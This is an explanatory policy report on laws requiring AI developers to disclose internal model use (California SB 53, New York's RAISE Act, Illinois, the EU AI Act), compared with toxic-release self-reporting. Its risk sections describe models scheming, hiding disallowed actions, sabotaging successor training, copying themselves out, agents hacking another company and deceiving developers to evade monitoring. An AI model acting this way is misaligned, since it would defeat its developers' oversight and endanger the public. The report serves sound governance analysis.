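# Mandatory disclosure of internal AI deployment and what self-reporting regimes achieve

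## What internal deployment is and how disclosure could reduce its risks

Internal deployment is the use of an AI model by its developer's own staff or systems, whether or not the developer ever releases it. Staff use new models to write code, run experiments and test other models, often for weeks or months before the public hears of them, and some models never leave the company. California and New York have passed laws that require large developers to report on the risks of this use, and several researchers want governments to ask for much more. It is too early to tell whether such reports make anyone safer. Older self-reporting rules have a longer record, especially those for the Toxics Release Inventory, a public US register in which factories declare their own releases of toxic chemicals.

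Definitions of internal deployment differ. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research group Apollo Research, counts only systems that are available exclusively to the organisation that built them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) instead counts any model that does "privileged" work, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the company's core infrastructure, even if customers can also buy access to it. If a reporting rule used the exclusive definition, a developer's duty to report would end when it released the model, even though the model would go on doing the same work inside the company.

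### Mythos Preview and automated AI research

On 24 February 2026, the AI company Anthropic made an early version of its model Mythos Preview widely available to its staff. Before that, it held a 24-hour review, the first of its kind at the company, to gain some assurance that the model would not damage internal systems. It announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, but gave access to only a small number of partners because Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own. Anthropic gives this account in the model's system card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its tests.

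Six weeks of internal use is not unusually long. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). For recent models, the paper adds, outsiders often do not know how long this period lasted. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic said it had no current plans to release the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

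Much of this work is automated AI research, in which AI systems help build AI by writing training code, running experiments and proposing methods. By August 2026, Anthropic's models wrote a "large majority" of the code that went into its production codebases, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). A company whose best model speeds up its research has a reason to keep that model away from competitors, and Stix's group and Delaney's both expect this to widen the gap between what developers have and what the public sees.

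### How internal use differs from public use

A publicly sold AI model refuses many harmful requests, runs behind content filters and is available to customers only through a narrow interface. Many of these restrictions may be absent inside the company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request and which researchers use because refusals interfere with their work. Internal systems may also read the company's private code, write to parts of it, start training runs and call on other AI systems. None of this is reckless in itself, since the users are known employees and the company controls the environment, but a fault in such a system can affect much more than a fault in a chatbot can.

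Problems with internal models are also less likely to come to light. When a public model misbehaves, users complain, academics publish and journalists write about it. Internal use produces no such reports, and regulators cannot independently find out which systems exist or what they do.

In April 2025, Stix and colleagues acknowledged that their account of weaker internal safeguards was speculative because outsiders could not see how companies used their models internally. Anthropic's own documents now support part of that account. According to the *Claude Mythos Preview system card*, staff gave the model "greater affordances and less frequent human-interaction" than earlier models because it had seemed so reliable. After the 2026 incidents with unreleased models, the company extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. It also began building controls to stop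 employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. So Anthropic, which publishes more than most developers about its internal use, had gaps in its earlier safeguards.

### The risks

The concern about internal deployment took its present form in January 2025, when METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. Developers' safety policies at the time centred on testing a model before release. That approach suits cars, toys and medicines, which mainly endanger the customer. METR argued that a powerful model can endanger the public while it is still on the company's own computers, because thieves may steal it, employees may misuse it, or it may pursue goals nobody intended. That April, Stix and colleagues added a fourth risk, that AI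 progress could become too fast for anyone to oversee.

Misbehaviour by the model is the least familiar of these risks. A misaligned model has goals that differ from what its developers intended, and a scheming model hides the difference. If a company used such a model in its research, the model could corrupt its successor's training data, weaken safety research or copy itself out of the company. Researchers have seen clumsy forms of scheming in controlled experiments. There is less evidence from ordinary use, though Anthropic has reported rare cases of its models taking clearly disallowed actions, and rarer ones in which a model seemed to hide what it had done. In April 2026, Anthropic judged the overall risk from misalignment to be very low, but higher than for earlier models.

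Employees could use a helpful-only model to carry out a cyberattack or work on a biological weapon, or they could tamper with the next model's training. METR pointed out that someone could steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) as soon as training ends. Delaney and colleagues doubt that an internal model would be easier for outsiders to steal than a public one, and worry more about insiders helping them.

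Stix and colleagues give a rough calculation for the fourth risk. Suppose training algorithms improve threefold each year, so that after a year a developer reaches the same performance with a third of the computing power. Efficiency then grows as E(t) = E₀ × 3^t, with t in years. If automated research raises the yearly gain to ninefold, the formula becomes E(t) = E₀ × 9^t, and a year's progress at the old rate takes half a year, because 9^0.5 = 3. Stix and colleagues call this a tripling of the rate, but the exponential growth rate only doubles. Tripling it would give a 27-fold yearly gain and cut the time to four months. The calculation assumes that the speed-up lasts and that nothing else, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments, slows the work.

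Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the same doubling, two years of progress in one. The company judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed this threshold, but it was less confident than it had been about any earlier model. In August 2026 it said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Such an acceleration could come almost entirely from better software, without new data centres for outsiders to notice, so they would learn of it mainly from the developer.

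### The chain from report to conduct

In *Framing Rules*, Karkkainen draws on environmental law to explain why a regulator might require reports instead of simply forbidding what is dangerous, and the reasoning carries over well to AI. A regulator must justify a restriction with detailed evidence, but the firm holds most of that evidence and gains nothing by handing it over. A duty to disclose is meant to get that evidence to the regulator.

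Disclosure does not reduce risks by itself, though. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) describes an "action cycle" in which people use new information to make different choices, and firms then respond to those choices. For a firm that reports on itself, the cycle can be reduced to five steps, each of which depends on the one before.

1. The firm measures. A developer that keeps no logs of what its agents do has nothing to report.
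2. The firm reports truthfully, even where the truth invites trouble.
3. Someone reads the report and understands it.
4. The reader can act on it, by selling shares, resigning, sending an inspector or going to court.
5. The firm changes its conduct, and not merely its figures. A fall in the reported number without a matching fall in the thing itself is a paper reduction.

Two of the cases that Fung and colleagues compare show how much disclosure depends on whether people can use the information. From 1997 Los Angeles County made restaurants post a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window. More diners chose restaurants with an A, hygiene improved, and hospital admissions for food-related illness fell. State rules on disclosing medical errors achieved little. It often took an expert investigation to tell an error from bad luck, most patients ignored the hospital report cards, and patients in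 an emergency had little chance to compare hospitals. The comparison makes self-reporting look a little better than it should, because government inspectors graded the restaurants in Los Angeles, whereas hospitals had to report their own errors.

Internal deployment looks more like the hospital case, because an unreleased model has no customers who could stop using it. The likely readers of a disclosure are regulators, investors, employees, journalists and rival developers. Charnock and colleagues warn that a published figure showing a large shift of computing power to internal use could push rivals to speed up their own automated research.

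Sceptics doubt that the chain works for disclosure in general. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) examined eighteen disclosure policies and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to its intended users. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, a law review article, concludes that environmental disclosure rules often fail to change behaviour, and that the promising ones work through law rather than persuasion or market pressure. If that holds for AI, the fourth link requires a reader with legal powers.

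Disclosure can also reduce risks without outside pressure. A firm that has to measure something for the first time may discover a problem and fix it before anyone else reads the report. Managers may also compare their firm with its peers. Tomar (2022) found that emissions fell by 7.9% after the United States made thousands of manufacturing facilities report their greenhouse gases, and attributes much of the drop to this kind of benchmarking, which requires published figures but not public anger. Something similar could happen at AI developers. In its risk update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic listed errors it had found in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. A duty to report could lead developers to find such errors, though Anthropic might have found these anyway.

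### Who gets the report, and what is in it

Anyone can read a public disclosure, while a confidential filing goes only to a regulator. Publication reaches more readers and lets developers see how they compare with one another, but publishing some facts is dangerous. Delaney and colleagues would put everything about insider threats into a confidential annex, because a description of who has access and how the company vets them would help an employee who intends harm. They also advise developers deciding what to redact to consider that a misbehaving AI system might read the published version. Charnock and colleagues would publish summaries and send sensitive details, such as exact computing budgets, to regulators or to auditors bound to secrecy.

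If disclosures are confidential, the third and fourth links depend on one office, but disclosure could still work. An LSE article (2024) on the Toxics Release Inventory argues that regulators read disclosures too, and look harder at a firm whose figures are worse than they expected. This requires a regulator with enough staff and expertise to form such expectations.

What a report contains matters as much as who receives it. Some reports give quantities. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting what share of a company's internal computing for running models goes to internally deployed ones, how long models work without human steering, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Other reports record incidents. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend a system for incident reports alongside general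 transparency, arguing that even perfect safety policies will not prevent every bad outcome.

A third kind of disclosure is a judgement of risk. Delaney and colleagues want developers to write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It should address whether the model or an insider has the means, motive and opportunity to do serious harm, and include the strongest objections to its conclusion. They expect arguments that the means are lacking to fail first, as models become more capable.

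These reports go wrong in different ways. A firm can lower a reported quantity by changing how it counts. Incidents go unreported because nobody noticed them or because someone decided they did not qualify. A firm can also honestly misjudge a risk.

### Pollution as a comparison

Most of the measured evidence on self-reporting concerns pollution, and the comparison with AI has a serious weakness. A factory releases a physical amount of toxic chemicals each year. It may estimate that amount badly or dishonestly, but an inspector with an instrument can check at least some of it. An estimate of catastrophic risk from AI is a judgement about events that are supposed to be very rare. Anthropic's definition for regulatory purposes includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths and damage of a billion dollars. Suppose one developer runs a 1% chance of such an event each year and another runs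 a 0.1% chance. The first has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one, and the second has about a 99% chance. Although the first developer is ten times as dangerous, ten years without such an event would barely help an outsider tell them apart.

Tests of the models should fill the gap, but they are becoming less informative. Bommasani and colleagues point to the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation, and Anthropic acknowledged in the Mythos Preview system card that its capability assessments increasingly rely on subjective judgement. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* observed the same problem in an earlier risk report. The models had become too capable for most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied on softer evidence such as a staff survey. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes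 settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, but those labels don't show how much the risk had grown.

The AI risk report may more closely resemble the environmental impact statement, in which a US federal agency must forecast a project's effects before going ahead. Karkkainen finds these open-ended forecasts extremely costly to produce, and notes critics' complaint that they tend to arrive after the agency has in effect decided. AI risk reports can also come late. Anthropic published its risk update on Mythos Preview the day it announced the model, after staff had been using it for six weeks. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* argues that the company's own policy probably called for such a discussion within 30 days.

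Quantities of internal use fit the pollution comparison better, because a company can count unreviewed changes to training code and hours of unsupervised AI work. But these are only proxies for risk. Halving the number of unreviewed changes might halve the risk or leave it unchanged, depending on which changes the reviewers read and whether they would recognise sabotage. Reporting of toxic releases has a milder version of this problem, because some manufacturers may have cut their reported releases by switching to unlisted chemicals that were perhaps more toxic.

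## Laws that require reports on internal use

California, New York and Illinois now have laws that make large AI developers report to the state on the risks of internal use. Only California's was in force by December 2026. New York and Illinois copied most of its wording, so their laws will give American officials little information about unreleased models beyond what California's already requires. The European Union's AI Act may also cover internal models, but its text is ambiguous.

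### Whom California's law covers, and for which risks

Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind the law. AI companies have much of the relevant expertise, so lawmakers let them design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it. Government bodies check the companies' claims, and later policy can draw on the evidence.

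California's law covers a developer once it starts training a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, even if it hasn't released anything. Most of the duties that matter for internal use apply only to a "large frontier developer", which also had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. California does not require these companies to register. As Kwon and Casper point out, officials have to work out which companies meet these thresholds, and the size of a training run is hard to determine from outside.

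The law deals only with "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to a single very large incident. Either of two thresholds is enough: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

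- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Harm does not count if it comes from information that is publicly available elsewhere or from lawful activity by the federal government. Investors' losses on their shares are not property damage.

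The words "storage" and "use" clearly extend the definition to models that never leave the company, but it fits some risks of internal use better than others. It lists a model escaping its developer's control. It may not cover an employee who personally directs an unrestricted model through a cyberattack, because the cyberattack clause applies only to conduct without meaningful human oversight. It also leaves out the risk that automated research could make AI progress too fast to oversee, unless the acceleration leads to one of the listed events. A developer could therefore double the speed of its research and still report, under this definition, that catastrophic risk had not changed.

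### The published framework

Every large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" on its website that describes how it handles catastrophic risk. Three of the ten required topics directly concern internal use. The developer must describe how it reviews risks and safeguards when deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally", how it protects unreleased weights from theft and tampering, and how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. If it does, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years.

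Each developer decides how demanding its framework is. In its 2025 analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained that developers only have to say whether and how they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. Once the framework is public, though, the developer must comply with it, and the state can seek a fine if it does not.

Holding developers to their own promises may be the strongest part of the law, but it also gives them a reason to write loosely. A developer that promises to read its agents' logs every week breaks the law if it skips a week, while a promise of "appropriate monitoring" contains almost nothing a court could enforce. *Trust but Verify* lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California has to make in implementing the law.

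### The confidential summary

SB 53 requires only one regular document specifically about internal use. Every three months, a large frontier developer must send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from using its frontier models internally. The developer can instead specify another "reasonable schedule" in writing, and the office does not have to agree to it.

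The statute does not specify what an internal-use summary must contain, although the California Legislature's findings called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". In the summary, a developer need not name the model or report what work it does, what tests the developer ran or which safeguards failed. For incident reports, by contrast, the statute requires the office's form to cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and any link to internal use. The Cal OES page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, which links to the filing portal, repeats the statute's sentence about summaries without adding any detail.

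Another difficulty is that the clause requires a summary of "any" assessments but does not itself require the developer to make one. That duty comes indirectly from the framework, which must describe how the developer assesses internal-use risk and which the developer must follow. A company whose framework provides for one assessment a year could presumably send one summary of that assessment and three notes reporting nothing new.

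The office must restrict access to internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Lawmakers justified the exemption by saying that such documents might contain information that could threaten public safety. The statute requires the office to review incident reports but not internal-use summaries. Kwon and Casper read the law as letting officials pass reports to the governor, the legislature and other agencies, but the clause they cite names only incident reports and whistleblowers' reports.

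Whether anyone reads the summaries closely depends on a few employees of California's Office of Emergency Services. SB 53 gives them no power to demand the tests behind a summary, so they can't easily follow up if they doubt it.

### Public reports and incident reports

The law requires a large developer to publish a transparency report on each new frontier model before or when it deploys the model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so internal use never triggers this report, however long it lasts. For example, Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks without having to publish one.

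Incident reports can arise from internal use. The law recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

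All frontier developers, large or not, must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

Only the deception clause can apply before anyone has suffered harm. The theft of an unreleased model's weights need not be reported unless injury or catastrophe follows. The definition soon proved narrow. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, the state said the event fell below the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

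### Penalties, false statements and whistleblowers

Only the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. For a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, that maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue. Smaller developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers.

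The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models or about how the developer manages that risk. It exempts only statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but careless claim can still break the law. But the exception is wide for internal use, because reasonable people differ a great deal about the probability of rare catastrophes, and an official who has only a summary would struggle to show that an estimate was unreasonable.

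SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not retaliate against them for reporting a violation of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with authority to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and share the reports it receives with officers and directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

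Many people who work with internal models probably fall outside this group. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments to the bill had narrowed who qualifies for the special protection. Journalists are not among those to whom covered employees may report. California's general whistleblower law protects any California-based employee who reports a suspected breach of SB 53, such as a false statement or a violation of the published framework, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for staff at AI companies. If the danger broke no rule, the general law would not help, for example, a researcher working to speed up training who noticed an agent editing its own logs.

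### A model used for nine months and never released

Suppose a large frontier developer finishes training a model in December. Its staff use the model from January through September to write training code and run experiments, then retire it without giving any outsider access. SB 53 would result in the following documents.

| Document | When it appears | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Already on the website; a new version within 30 days of any material change | Anyone, apart from redacted passages |
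| The developer's own risk assessments | Whenever its framework provides for them | The developer's staff |
| Summary of internal-use assessments | Three times on the default schedule, perhaps less often on one the developer specifies | Emergency Services staff with a specific need to know |
| Transparency report | Never, because the developer does not deploy the model | No one |
| Critical safety incident report | Only after one of the four kinds of incident | Emergency Services; officials may pass it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies |
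| The state's annual incident report | From 2027 | The legislature, the governor and the public, as anonymised totals |
| Covered employee's report | Only if an employee comes forward | The attorney general, a federal authority or people inside the company; the public sees anonymised totals |

If no incident occurs and no employee complains, the state receives three summaries and the public receives nothing about this model. The framework is public, but the developer may have written it before the model existed. Filing none of the summaries would cost the developer at most $3 million, if a court counted each omission as a separate violation.

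The gap may persist after the model is retired. Suppose the model did much of the work of building a successor, which the company then sells. The company must produce a transparency report for the successor, but the law does not require the report to cover how much of the successor an AI system built or how closely humans checked that work.

A company can choose to tell the public more, as Anthropic did in August 2026 when it disclosed its unreleased Model 2. It can also bind itself to do so, because SB 53 requires a developer to keep any promise in its framework to publish risk reports on internal models. The developer can still remove the promise, as long as it publishes the new framework with a justification within 30 days.

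### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, with agreed amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53 (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definitions of catastrophic risk, critical safety incident and deployment as SB 53, so the nine-month model would not trigger a public transparency report in New York either.

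The main difference is the regulator. Developers send their internal-use summaries to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, every quarter unless the office agrees to another schedule. The office may send the summaries to other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the attorney general. Large developers must also file a statement naming themselves, their owners and a contact, and renew it at least every two years. The office publishes a list of the developers that have filed and charges them for its running costs.

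New York's office can also make rules, and may consider new reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. It could use this power to specify what an internal-use summary must contain. SB 53 lets California's office make rules only to accept equivalent federal incident reporting. From 2028, New York's office may include in its annual report anything it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The report could therefore describe internal use in general terms, provided it reveals no trade secrets or security details.

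Developers in New York must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, while SB 53 does not include the words "in detail". *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls the frameworks under the two laws identical, but Kodama and Chen think New York's must be more detailed. The wording supports Kodama and Chen, though much will depend on how the office interprets it.

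New York's law is weaker in two respects. It has no whistleblower provisions, and it applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York State. The location requirement hardly matters for a public chatbot, which will have users there, but a company could train and run an internal model entirely in other states.

### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third state with such a law and the first to require a yearly independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Large developers must send the state's emergency management agency regular summaries of their internal-use risk assessments, and must report critical safety incidents to the agency and the attorney general within 72 hours (Illinois Senate Republicans, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency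 standards*, 2026).

Under the version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the Illinois Senate passed, developers must register from 1 January 2027, and the framework and the audit become compulsory a year later. The clause on internal-use summaries has no delayed start of its own. It follows California's wording and likewise doesn't specify what the summaries must contain, but the agency must agree to any schedule other than quarterly.

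The audit could matter more for internal use than the summaries. It covers the whole section of the act that contains the framework, the summaries and the ban on false statements. The auditor gets all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, and must assess the developer's internal controls in detail. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. If the nine-month model were in use in 2028, an outside auditor could compare what the company told the state about it with the company's own assessments.

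The auditor checks whether the developer follows its own framework, so a developer with an undemanding framework can pass the audit and still run serious risks. The developer also chooses and pays its auditor. To limit the resulting pressure on the auditor, the act forbids either side to hold a financial interest in the other and bans payments that depend on the audit's result.

### Whether the EU's AI Act reaches internal models

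Unlike the three state laws, the EU's AI Act does not expressly mention internal use. It applies to companies that place AI on the European market or put it into service there, but does not specify whether a developer does either when its own staff start using a model. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) calls this an open question and sets out four readings of Article 2(1) under which the Act would apply.

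1. A developer "puts into service" an AI system when it makes the system available for its own use in the EU. The Act's definition of the phrase includes supply "for own use".
2. A developer "places on the market" an internal system when it makes the system available for business use in the EU, and its own business counts.
3. A developer based in the EU, or the European staff of a foreign one, is a "deployer" of the internal systems it uses.
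4. The Act covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU. An American developer would therefore come under it by giving its European staff the output of an internal system that runs in the United States.

All four readings concern AI systems, meaning models together with the tools and permissions that make them usable. But the Act's rules on large-scale risks apply to general-purpose AI models, and for models Article 2(1)(a) mentions only placing on the market, not putting into service. A developer could therefore argue that purely internal use of a model is outside the Act. The developer could also cite the definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

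Apollo Research responds by citing Recital 97, an explanatory passage at the front of the Act, which treats a model as placed on the market once its provider has built it into a system that is in service. Companies nearly always do this with internal models, because a model without tools or access to the company's code can do little useful work. The argument is plausible, but recitals guide the interpretation of EU law and are not binding on their own.

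Two exceptions for research add to the uncertainty. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. Apollo Research reads this as covering only work done before any deployment, including internal deployment. Article 2(6) exempts systems developed and used for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Apollo Research, like Kwon and Casper, thinks this would not exempt a model that helps build commercial AI, because the Act distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products. They are probably right, though Apollo Research concedes that the European Commission might read "scientific" more broadly.

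Even if regulators accepted all four readings, a developer could avoid them by running a research model outside Europe and keeping the model and its output away from European staff.

### What the EU Code of Practice asks

The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI sets out one way to comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are among the signatories to its safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign and must show by other means that it complies with the Act. Signatories have had to follow the code since August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, according to Kodama and Chen's guide.

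For models within the Act's scope, the code's duties start well before release. Signatories must assess and reduce serious risks "along the entire model lifecycle", and reassess a model when its computing power or access to tools changes significantly. They must also protect models against insider threats, which include a model trying to copy itself out of the company. They promise not to retaliate against staff who report serious risks to the authorities.

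The code requires faster and broader incident reports than California does. A signatory must tell the EU's AI Office about serious disruption to critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within fifteen. Stolen weights count as a cybersecurity breach, so a signatory must report the theft even if no one is hurt. Each report must also analyse the root cause, which SB 53 does not require.

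Under the code, regulators routinely receive less information about a model that stays inside the company. The most informative document is the Model Report, which contains detailed evaluation results and describes what the model can do. Kwon and Casper point out that the developer must submit this report when it places the model on the market. Until then, regulators mainly receive the company's general safety framework and reports of any serious incidents. Apollo Research argues that Recital 97 makes internal use count as placing on the market. If so, the Model Report should arguably be due for internal use as well, but Kwon and Casper do not draw that conclusion.

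### Three gaps in the rules

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper compared the EU rules, SB 53, the RAISE Act and a proposed federal law. They found three gaps that could let internal systems escape oversight: unclear scope, assessments that cannot keep pace with changing systems, and regulators who do not know which systems exist.

One criticism of the California and New York laws is that neither defines "extensively" in "use it extensively internally", so a company could call months of productive work an experiment. This is a real problem but a smaller one than the criticism suggests, because the word appears only in the clause about reviewing risks before deciding on such use. The quarterly summaries and the duty to describe how the company manages internal-use risk apply to internal use of any extent.

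Their point about timing is harder to answer. They imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily and connects to new tools through February. By March the system may be able to do far more, although no single change was material under the company's own criteria. A company can also turn one assessed system into several variants that develop separately. Quarterly summaries would catch some of this, but only if the company repeated its assessment and chose to mention the changes. Released products change less often because customers want stable versions.

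The information gap is probably the most serious of the three. Officials in California and New York receive a company's account of its own risks, but they don't get the underlying data and have no independent way to check the account. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where US inspectors work on site with access to monitoring data, and with drug trials, where the regulator receives detailed protocols before testing begins. Officials can use New York's register to identify which companies to watch, but not which internal systems those companies run. The Illinois audit, which became law after Kwon and Casper wrote, provides some independent checking, though it is annual and retrospective.

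Their suggested remedies also have drawbacks. Lawmakers could make duties depend on what a system does, such as whether it has access to sensitive infrastructure or does work the company relies on. This would target the right systems, but officials would again need the company to tell them what each system does. Lawmakers could instead make the duties apply once a company has used a set total amount of computing power to run a model. That would be easier to verify, but it might cover harmless systems and miss dangerous ones.

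### The record so far

California's government has acknowledged some of these weaknesses. In November 2026 a state report recommended state-set baseline standards, independent testing throughout training and deployment, wider incident reporting and more transparency about automated AI research, according to the governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These are proposals, and SB 53 still applies as passed unless federal law overrides it.

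There is very little evidence on how developers have complied. By early December 2026, there appeared to be no public count of the internal-use summaries California had received and no publicly known penalty under SB 53. The absence of known penalties is weak evidence of compliance, since outsiders cannot see the filings and the law has been in force for less than a year. The state's first annual report, due from 1 January 2027, will cover critical safety incidents. The law does not require the report to include how many internal-use summaries arrived, which companies sent them or whether the office followed up on them.

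## Toxic release reporting and its effect on emissions

The Toxics Release Inventory has required American factories to publish figures on their own pollution every year since the late 1980s. Reported releases fell by more than 40% in about a decade. Disclosure probably caused some of the fall, but nobody knows how much, because tighter air pollution rules and a voluntary clean-up programme overlapped with the reporting. The clearest evidence that anyone acted on the figures concerns regulators, who could already inspect plants and set limits, even though the inventory became famous as a regulation that worked through publicity alone.

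### What factories must report

Congress created the inventory in October 1986, in the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. Before then, nobody had systematically tracked toxic releases in the United States. The act was partly a response to the buried chemical waste at Love Canal, in New York State, and to the 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. *Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities* (Bui and Mayer, 2002) says these disasters showed that residents often didn't know what toxic substances local plants were using, so communities could not prepare for accidents. Other parts of the act therefore deal with emergency planning. The inventory was also meant to reduce routine releases without formally limiting them.

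The reporting rules appear in the U.S. Code's *Toxic chemical release forms* (2011). They originally covered manufacturing plants with ten or more full-time employees. Such a plant must report on a listed chemical if it uses more than 10,000 pounds of it in a year, or makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds. The second threshold started at 75,000 pounds and came down in two steps over the first three years. Both thresholds depend on how much of the chemical a plant handles, not how much it releases, so a plant that uses 9,000 pounds of a solvent need not report even if all of it evaporates.

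The plant files a separate form for each chemical, reporting how it uses the chemical, roughly how much it keeps on site, how it treats the waste, and how many pounds it releases into the air, water and land each year. A senior official signs the form, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) puts the figures in a public database.

The statute does not require plants to do any new monitoring of their releases. A plant can use measurements it already takes under other laws, and where it has none it can make "reasonable estimates". The official who signs the form certifies only that the figures are accurate "based upon reasonable estimates using data available to the preparer", in the wording reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Toxic chemical release reporting form and instructions*. Suppose a plant processes 500,000 pounds of a solvent and reports releasing 10,000 pounds because it assumes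 that 2% evaporates. If its engineers later revise that assumption to 1.5%, the reported figure falls to 7,500 pounds even though actual emissions have not changed.

Factories must report much more specific information than AI developers do in their internal-use summaries under California's SB 53. All factories use the same form and units to report on the same list of chemicals. Anyone may petition the EPA to add a chemical to the list, and the agency has 180 days to start the process or explain its refusal. If a state governor petitions and the EPA does neither in that time, it must add the chemical.

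### How far reported releases fell

In 1988, more than 22,000 facilities reported releasing nearly 5 billion pounds of listed chemicals, according to *Expansion of the Toxics Release Inventory Program*. Researchers often set aside the figures for 1987, the first year, as unreliable. For 2023, 21,669 facilities reported 3.3 billion pounds, according to an EPA summary. The 2023 total is about a third lower, but the two totals cover different sets of chemicals and industries. The EPA added 286 chemicals to the list in 1995 and seven industries, including metal mining and electric utilities, in 1998. It is still extending the list, and in February 2026 it announced the addition of another PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals (EPA, 2026).

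A fair comparison across years has to use the same list of chemicals. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, cited EPA data limited to the original chemicals, which showed a 42% decline from 1988, or nearly 1.5 billion pounds. That implies a starting total of about 3.5 billion pounds, well below the 5 billion that plants reported at the time, presumably because the EPA data exclude chemicals later removed from the list. Bui and Mayer report a similar decline of 43% over the first eleven years.

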